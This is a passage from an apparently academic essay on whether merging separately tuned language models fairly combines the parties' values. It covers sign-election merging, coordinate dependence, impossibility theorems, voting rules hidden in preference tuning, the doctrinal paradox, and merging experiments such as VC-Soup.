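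Before the further training, the vote's results were much worse. The MAPES merge alone scored 35.7, below the base model's 41.2, and its win rate on one open-ended test was 0.3%, compared with 29.8% for the base model. A plain average of the four experts, with no further training, scored 46.4. Kim and Lee did not design these tests as a matched comparison, so something other than the vote may have contributed. One possible cause is that keeping all the winning changes at full size moves the model too far from the base. The success of the full pipeline is weak evidence that a vote on parameters combines values well, because the merged model needed retraining on the same preferences before it worked.

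Kim and Lee point out that the four values were also compatible enough that some small change to the base model would have improved all four at once. There may be no such change when the parties' values are opposed.

### A pattern that no party holds

Once trimming is done, the election satisfies independence, since the result for each parameter depends only on the parties' changes to that parameter. Trimming itself violates the condition slightly, because whether a change survives depends on the size of the party's other changes. Independence was the condition behind most of the impossibility theorems, and it has a familiar effect here. Suppose three parties make changes of equal size with these signs:

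| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | + | + | + |
| Party 2 | + | − | − |
| Party 3 | − | + | − |
| Elected | + | + | − |

No party holds the pattern that wins the vote. If the columns were headed "safe", "helpful" and "give it", this would be the evaluators' paradox again. Parameters can't contradict one another, so the problem here is instead that no party has tuned or tested a model with this combination, and it may behave in a way that nobody wanted.

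A toy network, not taken from any published paper, shows that voting on each parameter can reverse a choice all the parties made. The network has three layers with one parameter each, all close to zero in the base model, and its score for giving an output is the product of the three. If each party changes every parameter by 1, up or down, their scores could be 1 × 1 × 1, 1 × (−1) × (−1) and (−1) × 1 × (−1). All three equal +1, so every party's copy gives the output. The majority values are 1, 1 and −1, which multiply to −1, so the merged model withholds the output. Plain averaging also fails, with a score of −1/27. Both rules keep any parameter on which the parties agree, but these parties reached the same output with different parameters.

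### A parameter is not a proposition

The three copies in that example compute the same function with different signs, because flipping the sign on both sides of a unit changes nothing overall. The election therefore counted sign differences that did not reflect any difference in behavior. Something similar may happen in real networks, since Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between copies tuned for the same task.

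The main objection to the third view is that parameters differ from the propositions a committee votes on. Committee members know what a proposition means before they vote on it, and its meaning doesn't depend on their other votes. But what a parameter does depends on the rest of the network and on how the network is written down. Gong and Xu (2026), who developed TwistedMerge, a procedure for checking whether models can be aligned before merging, prove that a task vector is well defined only relative to a common coordinate system. If an engineer subtracts a model from an exact copy of itself, the task vector is zero, but if the engineer first reorders the copy's hidden units, it is not. An election on each parameter would count that difference as votes, even though the copy still behaves the same as the original.

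The parties start from the same base model, and every copy keeps its units in the same order, so the parties share a common coordinate system. This meets Gong and Xu's condition and is probably why merging by sign works at all.

It holds less well if the parties tune *adapters*, which are small add-ons that many developers train instead of the full model. A typical adapter stores its change to a large matrix as a product of two thin ones, BA. Many different pairs of thin matrices have the same product, and a shared base model does not determine which pair a party ends up with. Gong and Xu rewrote the thin matrices of small image-recognition adapters without changing any adapter's behaviour. When they averaged the thin matrices directly, up to 58% of the merged model's predictions changed with the rewriting. When they multiplied the matrices before merging, no predictions changed. Parties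 who use adapters should therefore merge the products.

With full matrices, too, a shared base model supplies a common coordinate system, but others are possible. Gong and Xu give a simple case for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten doesn't change what the network computes. If an engineer does this to the base model and every copy, the parties' changes to any one parameter all scale by the same factor, so the balance of votes stays the same. But the changes to the incoming weights are now ten times larger, so the trimming step will keep more of them and fewer of the others.

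Rotating a model's hidden coordinates affects the vote. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, explains that language models with a common type of normalisation allow any such rotation if the adjacent parameters change to match. The rotated model gives the same outputs, but each new parameter is a mixture of old ones. The example below has two parties and two parameters. It describes the same changes first by the parameters themselves and then by their sum and difference.

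| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Party 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Result of TIES-Merging, without trimming | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −6 |

A vote on the parameters changes parameter 1 by +3. A vote on their sum and difference gives 3 and −6, which changes parameter 1 by −1.5 and parameter 2 by +4.5. If the model gives a certain output whenever parameter 1 has gone up, whether the merged model gives that output depends on which description the engineer used. Plain averaging changes the parameters by +0.5 and +2.5 under either description.

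Karasan argues that a measurement meant to describe what a model does should give the same result however that model is written. It seems reasonable to expect the same of a merge that is supposed to express the parties' collective values. Plain averaging meets this standard if the engineer rewrites the base model and all the copies in the same way, but election by sign doesn't. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) likewise calls TIES-Merging and a related method "inherently coordinate-dependent procedures". The coordinates can also limit which compromises are possible. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) notes that a merge that only scales each coordinate separately can't mix them, so the choice of coordinates determines which corrections the merged model can make.

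How much this matters in practice has to be tested. Karasan studied a different procedure, which uses a model's internal states to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Rewriting five language models without changing their outputs altered a median of 26% of those decisions. TIES-Merging could easily be tested in a similar way by rotating a base model and its copies together, merging them before and after the rotation, and counting how many disputed requests get a different answer.

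The original coordinates have a special role in training, because Adam, the training algorithm behind most language models, adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. Useful changes may therefore line up with these coordinates, which would be a good reason to expect sign elections to preserve skills. It would not make the parameters suitable for the parties to vote on, since the base model's developer settled the coordinates before any party had expressed a view.

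An engineer could instead rotate the model so that some coordinates match directions the parties recognise, such as the direction for harmfulness that researchers have found in some models. Voting along those coordinates would be much closer to voting on premises. But the parties would first have to agree on which directions to use and what each one means, so they would be choosing their agenda openly instead of inheriting it from the base model.

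## The view that values must be aggregated explicitly before tuning

To vote along directions they recognise, the parties would have to agree before the merge on what they are deciding. The fourth view holds that they should also agree on the whole rule for combining their values before anyone tunes a model. On this view, a merge of separately tuned copies does not represent any group, because the parameters leave out information that a fair compromise needs and nobody chose the rule by which the arithmetic resolves disagreements.

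### What a merge cannot see

Plain averaging and TIES-Merging use only the models' parameters, not data. Xu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation*, prove that every such rule can fail badly. For any such rule and any two different models, there are two datasets such that each model is nearly perfect on its own dataset and some other model is nearly perfect on both, but the merged model's average error on the pooled data is arbitrarily large.

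The proof uses linear regression, in which a model is a list of weights w and its answer to an input x is w·x, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of x. The merged weights ŵ can't equal both parties' weights, so they differ from at least one party's, say w₁, and the two models disagree on some input x₁. If party 1's data contain x₁ with w₁'s answer as the correct one, the merged model is wrong by x₁·(w₁ − ŵ), which grows without limit as x₁ is scaled up. Party 2's data can contain any input that isn't a multiple of x₁, with w₂'s answer as the correct one. Some model still fits both data points, because they impose only two conditions on the weights.

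For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), which average to (½, ½). Party 1's data contain the input (10, −10) with the answer 10, and party 2's contain (0, 1) with the answer 1. The merged model outputs 0 for party 1's input, while the weights (2, 1) give the right answer for both inputs. But if both parties' data had contained only the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, the same two models and their average would all have been correct. An engineer who sees only the parameters can't tell these situations apart.

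In practice, parties train their models on data they already have, so Xu and colleagues prove a second version in which a standard training method produces both models. The method places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, so examples far from the boundary don't affect it. Suppose party 1 accepts the case (1, 0) and rejects (−1, 0), so its model accepts any case with a positive first coordinate. Party 2 accepts (0, 1) and rejects (0, −1), so its model uses the second coordinate. The average of the two models accepts a case if its coordinates have a positive sum. Now suppose party 1 also accepts (2, −10). Its model already accepts this case, which is farther from the boundary than its other two, so training produces the same model as before. The merged model rejects the case, although a model that gives the first coordinate ten times the weight of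 the second gets all five cases right.

If preference tuning works at all like this, the cases a party finds obvious are most at risk, because they may not affect its copy. The theorem also concerns a situation where one model could satisfy all the parties. When parties want opposite answers to the same request, no joint model is good for both, and merging is a harder problem than the one in the proof.

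### How far a shared base model helps

Xu and colleagues emphasize that both results describe worst cases and don't contradict the practical success of merging. One could reply that a shared base model rules out those worst cases. Song and Zheng say a shared starting point is perhaps the most critical condition for a successful merge, but that the theory behind it is incomplete.

The proof works for any two different models, including those tuned from the same base model, but a shared base does limit the error. In the linear example, the error is at most the size of the input times the distance between w₁ and ŵ, so it stays small if inputs have a maximum size and the copies stay close together. Whether real copies stay close enough is an empirical question.

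The evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight adapters, trained on the same base model for different tasks. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst loss exceeded 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models' performance. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of merging method. When they averaged eight copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the merged model kept 98% of the accuracy on one language task. On another, a yes-or-no test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below guessing.

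Conflicts between parameters hardly predicted which merges failed, but differences between the copies' internal features did. If two copies' features for a request are a distance Δ apart, any merged feature is at least Δ/2 from one of them, a squared error of at least Δ²/4. With many copies, all a distance Δ from each other, the minimum squared error rises towards Δ²/2. Cao and colleagues derive a limit of this form, Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)) for features with d dimensions.

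Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, trained hundreds of adapters, each to correct a Llama model's wrong answer to one factual question, and merged them in random sets. A correction was more likely to survive the merge if the base model had already been close to answering correctly. The same pattern held for whole tasks. If the same is true of values, which nobody has tested, a party whose values are close to the base model's will keep more of them in the merge than a party whose values are far from it. Merging would then favour parties who agree with the base model's developer.

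### Merging many parties

Larger groups are harder to represent. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, treat each expert's parameter changes as random, with the same variance σ² for every expert and the same correlation ρ between any two. If n experts have equal mixing weights, the merged changes have variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.6σ² for two experts, 0.36σ² for five and 0.28σ² for ten. Each new expert reduces it by less than the last, and it never falls below 0.2σ² because a very large merge still keeps what the experts have in common. If the experts are unrelated (ρ = 0), the variance keeps falling towards zero, which is the same shrinkage towards the base model that affects unrelated task vectors.

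The inference from variance to performance is less certain, and the analysis assumes that the adapters' changes follow a bell curve. But tests of two methods that search for good merges show the expected plateau. With one method, the score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8 for two adapters to 15.8 for four, then fell to 15.4 for ten.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 10,866 merged models, which combined up to nine experts in mathematics, science and code. The average prediction error closely followed the formula L + A/(k + b), where k is the number of experts and L, A and b are constants for a given model size. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts, after which the error levelled off without rising. As k grows, the merged model approaches the base model plus the experts' average change, and the error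 from random differences between experts, A/(k + b), shrinks.

This helps a developer who wants broad skills more than a party that wants its own values represented. Each party's share of an equal merge of k models is 1/k, even when the average error has stopped changing. If half the parties make a disputed response more likely and the other half make it less likely by the same amount, their changes average close to zero, and the merged model roughly keeps the base model's answer.

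### A rule that someone can defend

According to the argument from legitimacy, a decision represents a group only if it follows a rule that someone chose, can state and can defend to the members it overrules. A merged model might therefore not represent its parties even if it scored well on every test. Conitzer and colleagues warn that improvised methods of combining feedback may marginalise some groups and create a basis for conflict between groups.

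The choice of aggregation rule matters because reasonable rules can produce different results from the same preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three responses to one request.

| Number of evaluators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Most evaluators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A third rule, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, which leaves B on top. Each response wins under one well-known rule, so the evaluators' rankings don't determine what the group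 wants until someone chooses a rule.

A merge also produces a winner, but which party wins may depend on the curvature of the network's later layers, how long each party trained or the coordinates in which the developer wrote the model. An engineer could give the losing party no reason for the result beyond the arithmetic. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that human feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. They note that asking people to rank neural networks by inspecting their parameters might meet only the last requirement.

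Defenders of merging can answer that the parties could agree on averaging as their rule and on the mixing weights, which would make the rule a deliberate choice. But the parties would be consenting to an operation whose effect on a disputed request they can't foresee. Although people accept unpredictable procedures such as lotteries, they usually know the odds.

### Putting a voting rule inside training

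Conitzer and colleagues propose a version of preference tuning with an explicit voting rule, which they call reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects requests, each with several candidate responses.
2. A jury replaces the single evaluator, and every juror ranks the responses.
3. A voting rule that the developer has named in advance combines the jurors' rankings into one.
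4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined rankings.
5. Further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, as usual.

If the jurors are the parties, each has stated a view on every request in the training data, and anyone can recompute the collective ranking.

A second version needs fewer rankings. The developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulates ratings from a representative population and combines them into the reward. In a third version, the developer uses no reward, but simulates a vote on the responses to each request and trains the language model to imitate the winner.

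Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a version that, unlike these, requires respondents to give reasons. Each respondent justifies a ranking by how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. If the list included "safe" and "helpful", this would resemble a premise-based procedure with openly chosen premises, although the system would combine the ratings in a way learned from the respondents' rankings instead of by an agreed rule.

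An explicit rule is still subject to the impossibility theorems, so the parties have to decide which of the theorems' conditions to give up. Strictly speaking, the rule also applies only to the requests that the jury ranked. The model has to generalise from these to all other requests, and no voting rule controls how it does so.

### Voting on whole policies

Another approach applies the voting rule to the model's behaviour as a whole. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider an agent that moves between situations by taking actions, and parties who agree on how the world works but assign different rewards. Having each party rank the agent's policies, or possible ways of behaving, would avoid choosing a scale for each party's rewards, but there are far too many policies to list.

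Alamdari and colleagues therefore use volume instead of counting. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a solid shape with flat sides. A party's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the party likes less. Multiplying all of a party's rewards by the same positive number does not change its ranks.

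With one request and three responses, the shape is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". In the earlier example, each of the two parties gives its favourite response a reward of 3, the compromise C a reward of 2 and the other party's favourite 0. Each party prefers "always C" to two-thirds of the triangle, but prefers an even lottery between A and B to only 37.5% of it. If party 1 tripled its rewards, the response with the highest total would change from C to A, but these shares would stay the same.

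Several voting rules can be applied to volumes. A Borda count adds up the parties' shares for each policy. The *quantile* rule maximises the lowest share, and so picks "always C" in the example. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every party a share of at least 1/e, about 37%, however many parties there are. The shape's centre of gravity is such a policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least that much volume on each side. Another rule lets 40% of the parties veto 40% of the policies. Each of the n parties in turn removes the part it likes least, about 1/n of the original volume, and the group picks a policy from what remains.

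They tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. The parties valued different warehouses and had rewards on different scales. Maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one party. When five parties each cared about a single warehouse, the Gini index of inequality (0 means complete equality) was 0.44 for the sum of rewards and 0.02 for both the Borda and quantile rules.

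The simulation had 243 situations and six actions. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of parties, situations and actions will require better algorithms. A language model faces far more situations than that, because every added fragment of text creates a new one. Nobody can yet run these rules on a language model's full policy, though the parties could apply the same idea to a short list of candidate responses.

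### The voting rule in ordinary tuning

The demand for an explicit rule also counts against the usual alternative to merging, which is to pool everyone's comparisons and tune one model. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The rule it hides is the Borda count. Define a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival z:

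Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the learned reward ranks responses in exactly this order: r(y) is greater than r(y′) if and only if Borda(y) is greater than Borda(y′). Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and give a short proof. Training adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one, so at the optimum

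Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

The theorem assumes a single request, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison. Real reward models learn from sparse data and score all responses with one network, so they only approximate the Borda count and can reverse a unanimous preference.

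In the example with 23 evaluators, most prefer B to C, but an ideal reward model would rank C first because C beats a random rival 54% of the time, compared with 52% for B and 43% for A. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. That step changes the voting rule to the Copeland count, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. The Copeland count ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and here all three tie with one win each.

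The hidden rule can also harm minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Tuning on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts low-income students much more.

Ordinary tuning also leaves its aggregation rule implicit, but that doesn't make merging legitimate. For ordinary tuning, researchers have identified the rule, listed the conditions under which it holds and proposed replacements. The nearest equivalent for merging, the logarithmic pool, depends on an approximation that may fail at realistic distances. Merging doesn't avoid the Borda count either, because if each party is a large group, such as a country, tuning its copy on its members' comparisons approximates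 a Borda count within the party. The merge then applies a different rule between parties.

### What the parties would have to share

Explicit aggregation has a practical drawback that merging avoids. The jury proposal requires all the parties to rank the same responses, and the volume-based rules require every party's reward function. A hospital that can't disclose its contested cases could rank responses to invented requests instead, but these might not cover the cases it cares about most.

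Xu and colleagues respond to their own theorem with a compromise, a merging method called ProDistill. Each party contributes a small sample of requests without answers. The method then finds a separate mixing weight for each party's change to each parameter, so that the merged model's features match each copy's features on that party's requests. It outperformed earlier methods by up to about 6% on image and language tasks. But it minimises the average squared mismatch across the parties, which is itself an aggregation rule. If two parties submit the same disputed request, the mismatch is smallest at the midpoint between their copies' features, and both parties might reject the resulting answer.

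The parties could also keep their data private and still use a voting rule of their choice, although this method is derived here and not published. Each party tunes a copy of the model and gives it to the engineer, who generates candidate responses to a shared set of requests. For each copy, the engineer ranks the responses by how much tuning raised their probability. The voting rule combines the rankings, and the engineer tunes one final model on the results. Only the order counts, so a party that trained with a weaker penalty gets no extra weight merely because its copy's preferences are stronger. The engineer has to run every copy on every candidate, and a copy's ranking may reflect an accident of its training. But the parties can inspect and correct the rankings before the vote, which they can't do with a task vector. If this works, the parties need an explicit rule but don't have to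 apply it before tuning their copies.

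## Whether a merged model stays consistent and keeps what the parties agree on

Parties who merge their models have to check the finished model's answers for contradictions and for cases where it overrules something they all accept, whereas an explicit rule can be checked for both faults before they adopt it. No one has published an experiment that tests for contradictions in merged models, so the case for expecting them rests on a derivation. The derivation assumes that the merged model's logits are the average of the copies' logits, which is at best roughly true.

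### The paradox in a model's likeliest answers

Suppose an engineer asks each evaluator's copy three yes-or-no questions about the disputed output, each in a separate conversation. A copy answers "yes" with probability 0.9 if its evaluator would say yes, and 0.1 otherwise. Averaging the copies' logits for each question gives the last row.

| Probability of "yes" | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
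| Evaluator 1's copy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evaluator 2's copy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evaluator 3's copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Merged model | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

If the merged model states its most likely answer to each question, it calls the output safe and helpful but declines to give it, the same inconsistency as in the evaluators' paradox.

The merged probabilities are also incoherent, although each copy's are coherent. An output that is 68% likely to be safe and 68% likely to be helpful must be at least 35% likely to be both, but the merged model gives "both" only 32%. This happens because the merge pools each question separately, and the result of a logarithmic pool depends on how the outcomes are divided up. The linear pool doesn't have this fault.

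Chatbots often pick answers at random according to their probabilities, so even an unmerged model sometimes contradicts itself. If the three answers are independent draws, the evaluators' copies break their own rule 17%, 17% and 25% of the time, and the merged model breaks it 48% of the time. A tester therefore has to compare the merged model with the copies rather than with a perfectly consistent model.

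The contradiction also depends on how confident the copies are. If evaluator 3's copy gave the output 99% of the time instead of 90%, the merged model would give it 52% of the time and the contradiction would disappear. If a user asks all three questions in one conversation, the model may adjust its later answers to take the earlier ones into account. Contradictions are therefore most likely between conversations, where no single user would notice them.

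### How often the paradox should arise

If all the copies are equally confident and their number is odd, averaging logits favours whichever answer most copies favour. The paradox then occurs as often in the merged model as it does under majority voting. Suppose each of three parties is equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently of everything else. Each party has four possible combinations of judgments, so the group has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, all equally likely. The paradox requires one party to accept both premises, another to accept only "safe" and the third to accept only "helpful". The parties can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

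List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the probability for larger groups and other distributions of opinion.

| Chance that a member accepts both / only "safe" / only "helpful" / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
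| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | about 100% |

The limit in the first row is 25% because the majority in a large group accepts each premise half the time, independently of the other, and so accepts both a quarter of the time. It nearly always rejects the conclusion, since only about a quarter of the members accept both premises. A slight tilt in opinion can move the limit to 100% or zero. List proved that the probability of the paradox approaches 100% as the group grows if members are more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both. It approaches zero if any of these inequalities is reversed.

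A group can contradict itself even when its members are competent. Suppose an output is both safe and helpful, and each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise. Each member then accepts both premises with probability 49%, so the majority in a large group will almost certainly accept each premise separately but reject the claim that both are true. If each member is right 75% of the time, the probability of accepting both rises to 56% and the paradox disappears. The threshold is √0.5, or about 71%.

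List's model treats all members as alike, whereas *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) lets an adversary choose each member's probabilities from a permitted set, after which the members judge independently. The paper proves that, if every combination of judgments has at least some minimum probability, then as the group grows the likelihood of the paradox is zero, falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/√n for n members, or stays above some fixed level. The 1/√n rate arises only when the conclusion repeats or negates a single premise. The evaluators' rule needs two premises, so the likelihood of the paradox is either zero, falls exponentially, or stays above a fixed level however many evaluators there are.

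In one of Liu and Xia's examples, every member accepts both premises with a probability of either 64% or 70%, and the probability of the paradox falls exponentially whatever the adversary does. In another, the adversary can choose between the first row of the table and a distribution close to the last row, and the paradox persists even if the adversary tries to prevent it. Simulations with a million trials for each choice of distributions agreed with the theorem.

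A merge will usually have few parties, so the first columns of the table matter most. It will also usually have many users, and at a rate of 9.4%, a thousand outputs with evenly disputed premises would produce about 94 contradictions. The rate is lower if parties who find an output safe also tend to find it helpful. If each party finds an output both safe and helpful 40% of the time, neither 40% of the time and exactly one 20% of the time, the rate falls to 2.4%. If the parties think safety and helpfulness conflict, and each finds an output only safe 40% of the time and only helpful 40% of the time, the rate is 9.6%.

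### How averaging can lose an agreement

Averaging keeps the parameter values that the parties share but, as the three-layer toy network showed, it can lose a judgment that they reached with different parameters. For example, suppose a model's score for giving an output is u × v, where u and v are two of its parameters. One party tunes them to (1, 1) and the other to (−1, −1). Both copies score 1, so both give the output. The average is (0, 0), which scores 0, so the merged model has no preference either way.

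For any two copies of this model, the merged score equals the average of their scores minus

¼(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)

In the example, this loss is ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1, which cancels the whole score. Merging copies at (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) would lose only 0.01. Merging therefore preserves a shared judgment if the copies are close together and both hold it by a comfortable margin.

On one reading of the example, u records whether the output is blunt or gentle, and v records whether bluntness is good or bad. The first party approves of the output because it finds it blunt and likes bluntness, while the second approves because it finds it gentle and likes gentleness. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" and argued that a group has less reason to respect an agreement if it depends on disagreements that happen to cancel out. On that view, it might even be right for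 the merged model to lose the agreement.

However, the same parameters could belong to two parties who agree about everything, because flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged. Merging gives the same result whether the agreement is genuine or spurious, and a tester can tell the two apart only by asking each copy about its premises. A shared base model helps because training that only raises the score from a base at (0.5, 0.5) will increase both parameters, so both parties end up on the same side. In this toy model, they would end up on opposite sides only if something else in their training caused it, such as a real difference in their reasons.

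If logits did average exactly, the merged model would always give response A a higher probability than response B when every copy does, because the average of positive log-odds is positive. Other agreements could still be lost. For example, the merged model could favor a response that every copy agrees is not the most likely, though the parties probably wouldn't object if that response was an acceptable compromise, like C in the earlier example.

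### Joint training can reverse a shared preference too

Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons can also lose an agreement, just as separate tuning can. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way can reverse a preference every annotator shares, if it scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. The theorem covers the standard training objective and a broad class of alternatives.

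This example simplifies theirs and uses illustrative numbers. Two annotators rank four responses A, B, D, C, from best to worst, and a third ranks them D, C, B, A. All three prefer D to C.

| Response | Features | Reward after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | −0.002 |

Training settles on weights of about (0.34, 0.19), which put C above D. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When annotators disagree about a pair, training penalises a large difference in reward in either direction. This stops the weights from growing large enough to satisfy every comparison. C and D have nearly the same features, so ranking them wrongly raises the loss very little. The disputed comparisons involve much larger differences, so they have more effect on the weights.

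A reward model that could score each response independently would not make this mistake, because it would follow the Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences. The mistake comes from having too few parameters for the data, and making the model somewhat richer doesn't remove it. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the reversal can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree k, with three annotators and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is four responses for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. They proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters. These are worst cases, so they don't establish how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

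Developers commonly reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, but Ge and colleagues proved that no rule using only these choices can guarantee that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences. Their own rule does guarantee this. It ranks responses from the top down, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. Under some further assumptions, the trained linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions.

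In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a correction to each response's linear score, using the smallest corrections that make the scores respect both unanimous and majority preferences. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes in the linear score. On real preference data, this linear score alone violated 16% fewer of these preferences than one trained in the standard way. They also point out a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

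Merging does better than joint training in the example above. Weights of (1, 4) reproduce the first two annotators' ranking, and weights of (−1, 0) reproduce the third's. Averaging the three annotators' weights gives about (0.33, 2.67), which assigns D a reward of 0.01 and C a reward of 0. If every party's linear reward puts D above C, any weighted average of those rewards does too. This follows from Ge and colleagues' set-up, although they don't discuss merging.

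Joint training and merging therefore lose agreements in different circumstances. Joint training can fail even when rewards are linear in the parameters, because one small model has to fit everyone's comparisons. Merging can fail when rewards are not linear, as with u × v, where joint training would easily reach a score of 1. Parties who tuned linearised copies would avoid the merging failure for any choice between two fixed answers to a question.

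But merging can keep a shared preference only if the copies have learned it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that weights of a fixed length can lose a preference even when there is only one annotator. Suppose the annotator's true weights are (0.5, 1) and three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the annotator prefers the third response to the second. The best weights of length one are about (1, 0.06), which reverse that preference. A strong KL penalty or a short training run might limit a party's copy similarly, and then every party could lose the same minor preference before the merge.

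### Experiments with conflicting values

Published experiments on merging conflicting values mostly report average reward scores, much as MAPES relied on benchmark averages. Average reward scores can show whether a merged model still improves on a value that the separately tuned copies improve on, but not whether its judgments are consistent with each other.

The two most informative studies come from largely the same group. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove conflicts from the data before tuning. They trained a reward model for each value and, for every pair of responses in the training data, measured how much higher each model scored the chosen response than the rejected one, on a common scale. The pair's consistency score is the cosine of the angle between the list of these differences and a list of ones. With two values, the consistency score is 1 if the differences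 are positive and equal. It is 0.32 if one difference is 2 and the other is −1, which means the second model scored the rejected response higher.

They dropped pairs with low scores and used the rest to tune one copy of Llama-2-7B for each value by direct preference optimization. They then averaged the copies with various mixing weights. The table gives their results for a threshold of 0.7, using dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better.

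| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Copy tuned for helpfulness, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Copy tuned for harmlessness, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Merge of copies tuned on all data | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Copy tuned for helpfulness, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Copy tuned for harmlessness, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of copies tuned on filtered data | 2.20 | 0.57 |

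Both filtered copies improve on the base model in both respects, and so does their merge. This is decent evidence that merging keeps improvements the copies share, but much weaker evidence that it can settle a dispute. Filtering raised the helpful copy's harmlessness from −2.56 to 0.12 before the merge, by discarding the cases where the values conflict. To filter this way, parties who merge because they disagree would have to discard the judgments they most wanted to combine, and share their reward models.

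Xu and colleagues added honesty as a third value in another test. The plain merge of unfiltered copies scored −1.38 on harmlessness, well below the base model's −0.52. The copies tuned for helpfulness and honesty were also less harmless than the base model, so the merge did not lose something the parties had agreed on. On the average of the three values, the plain merge scored 0.19, joint training on a weighted sum of the three objectives scored 1.42, and the filtered merge scored 2.39. The copy tuned for honesty alone scored 1.47, so the plain merge did worse on this measure than one party's own model. However, the average depends heavily on the honesty scores, which vary far more than the others.

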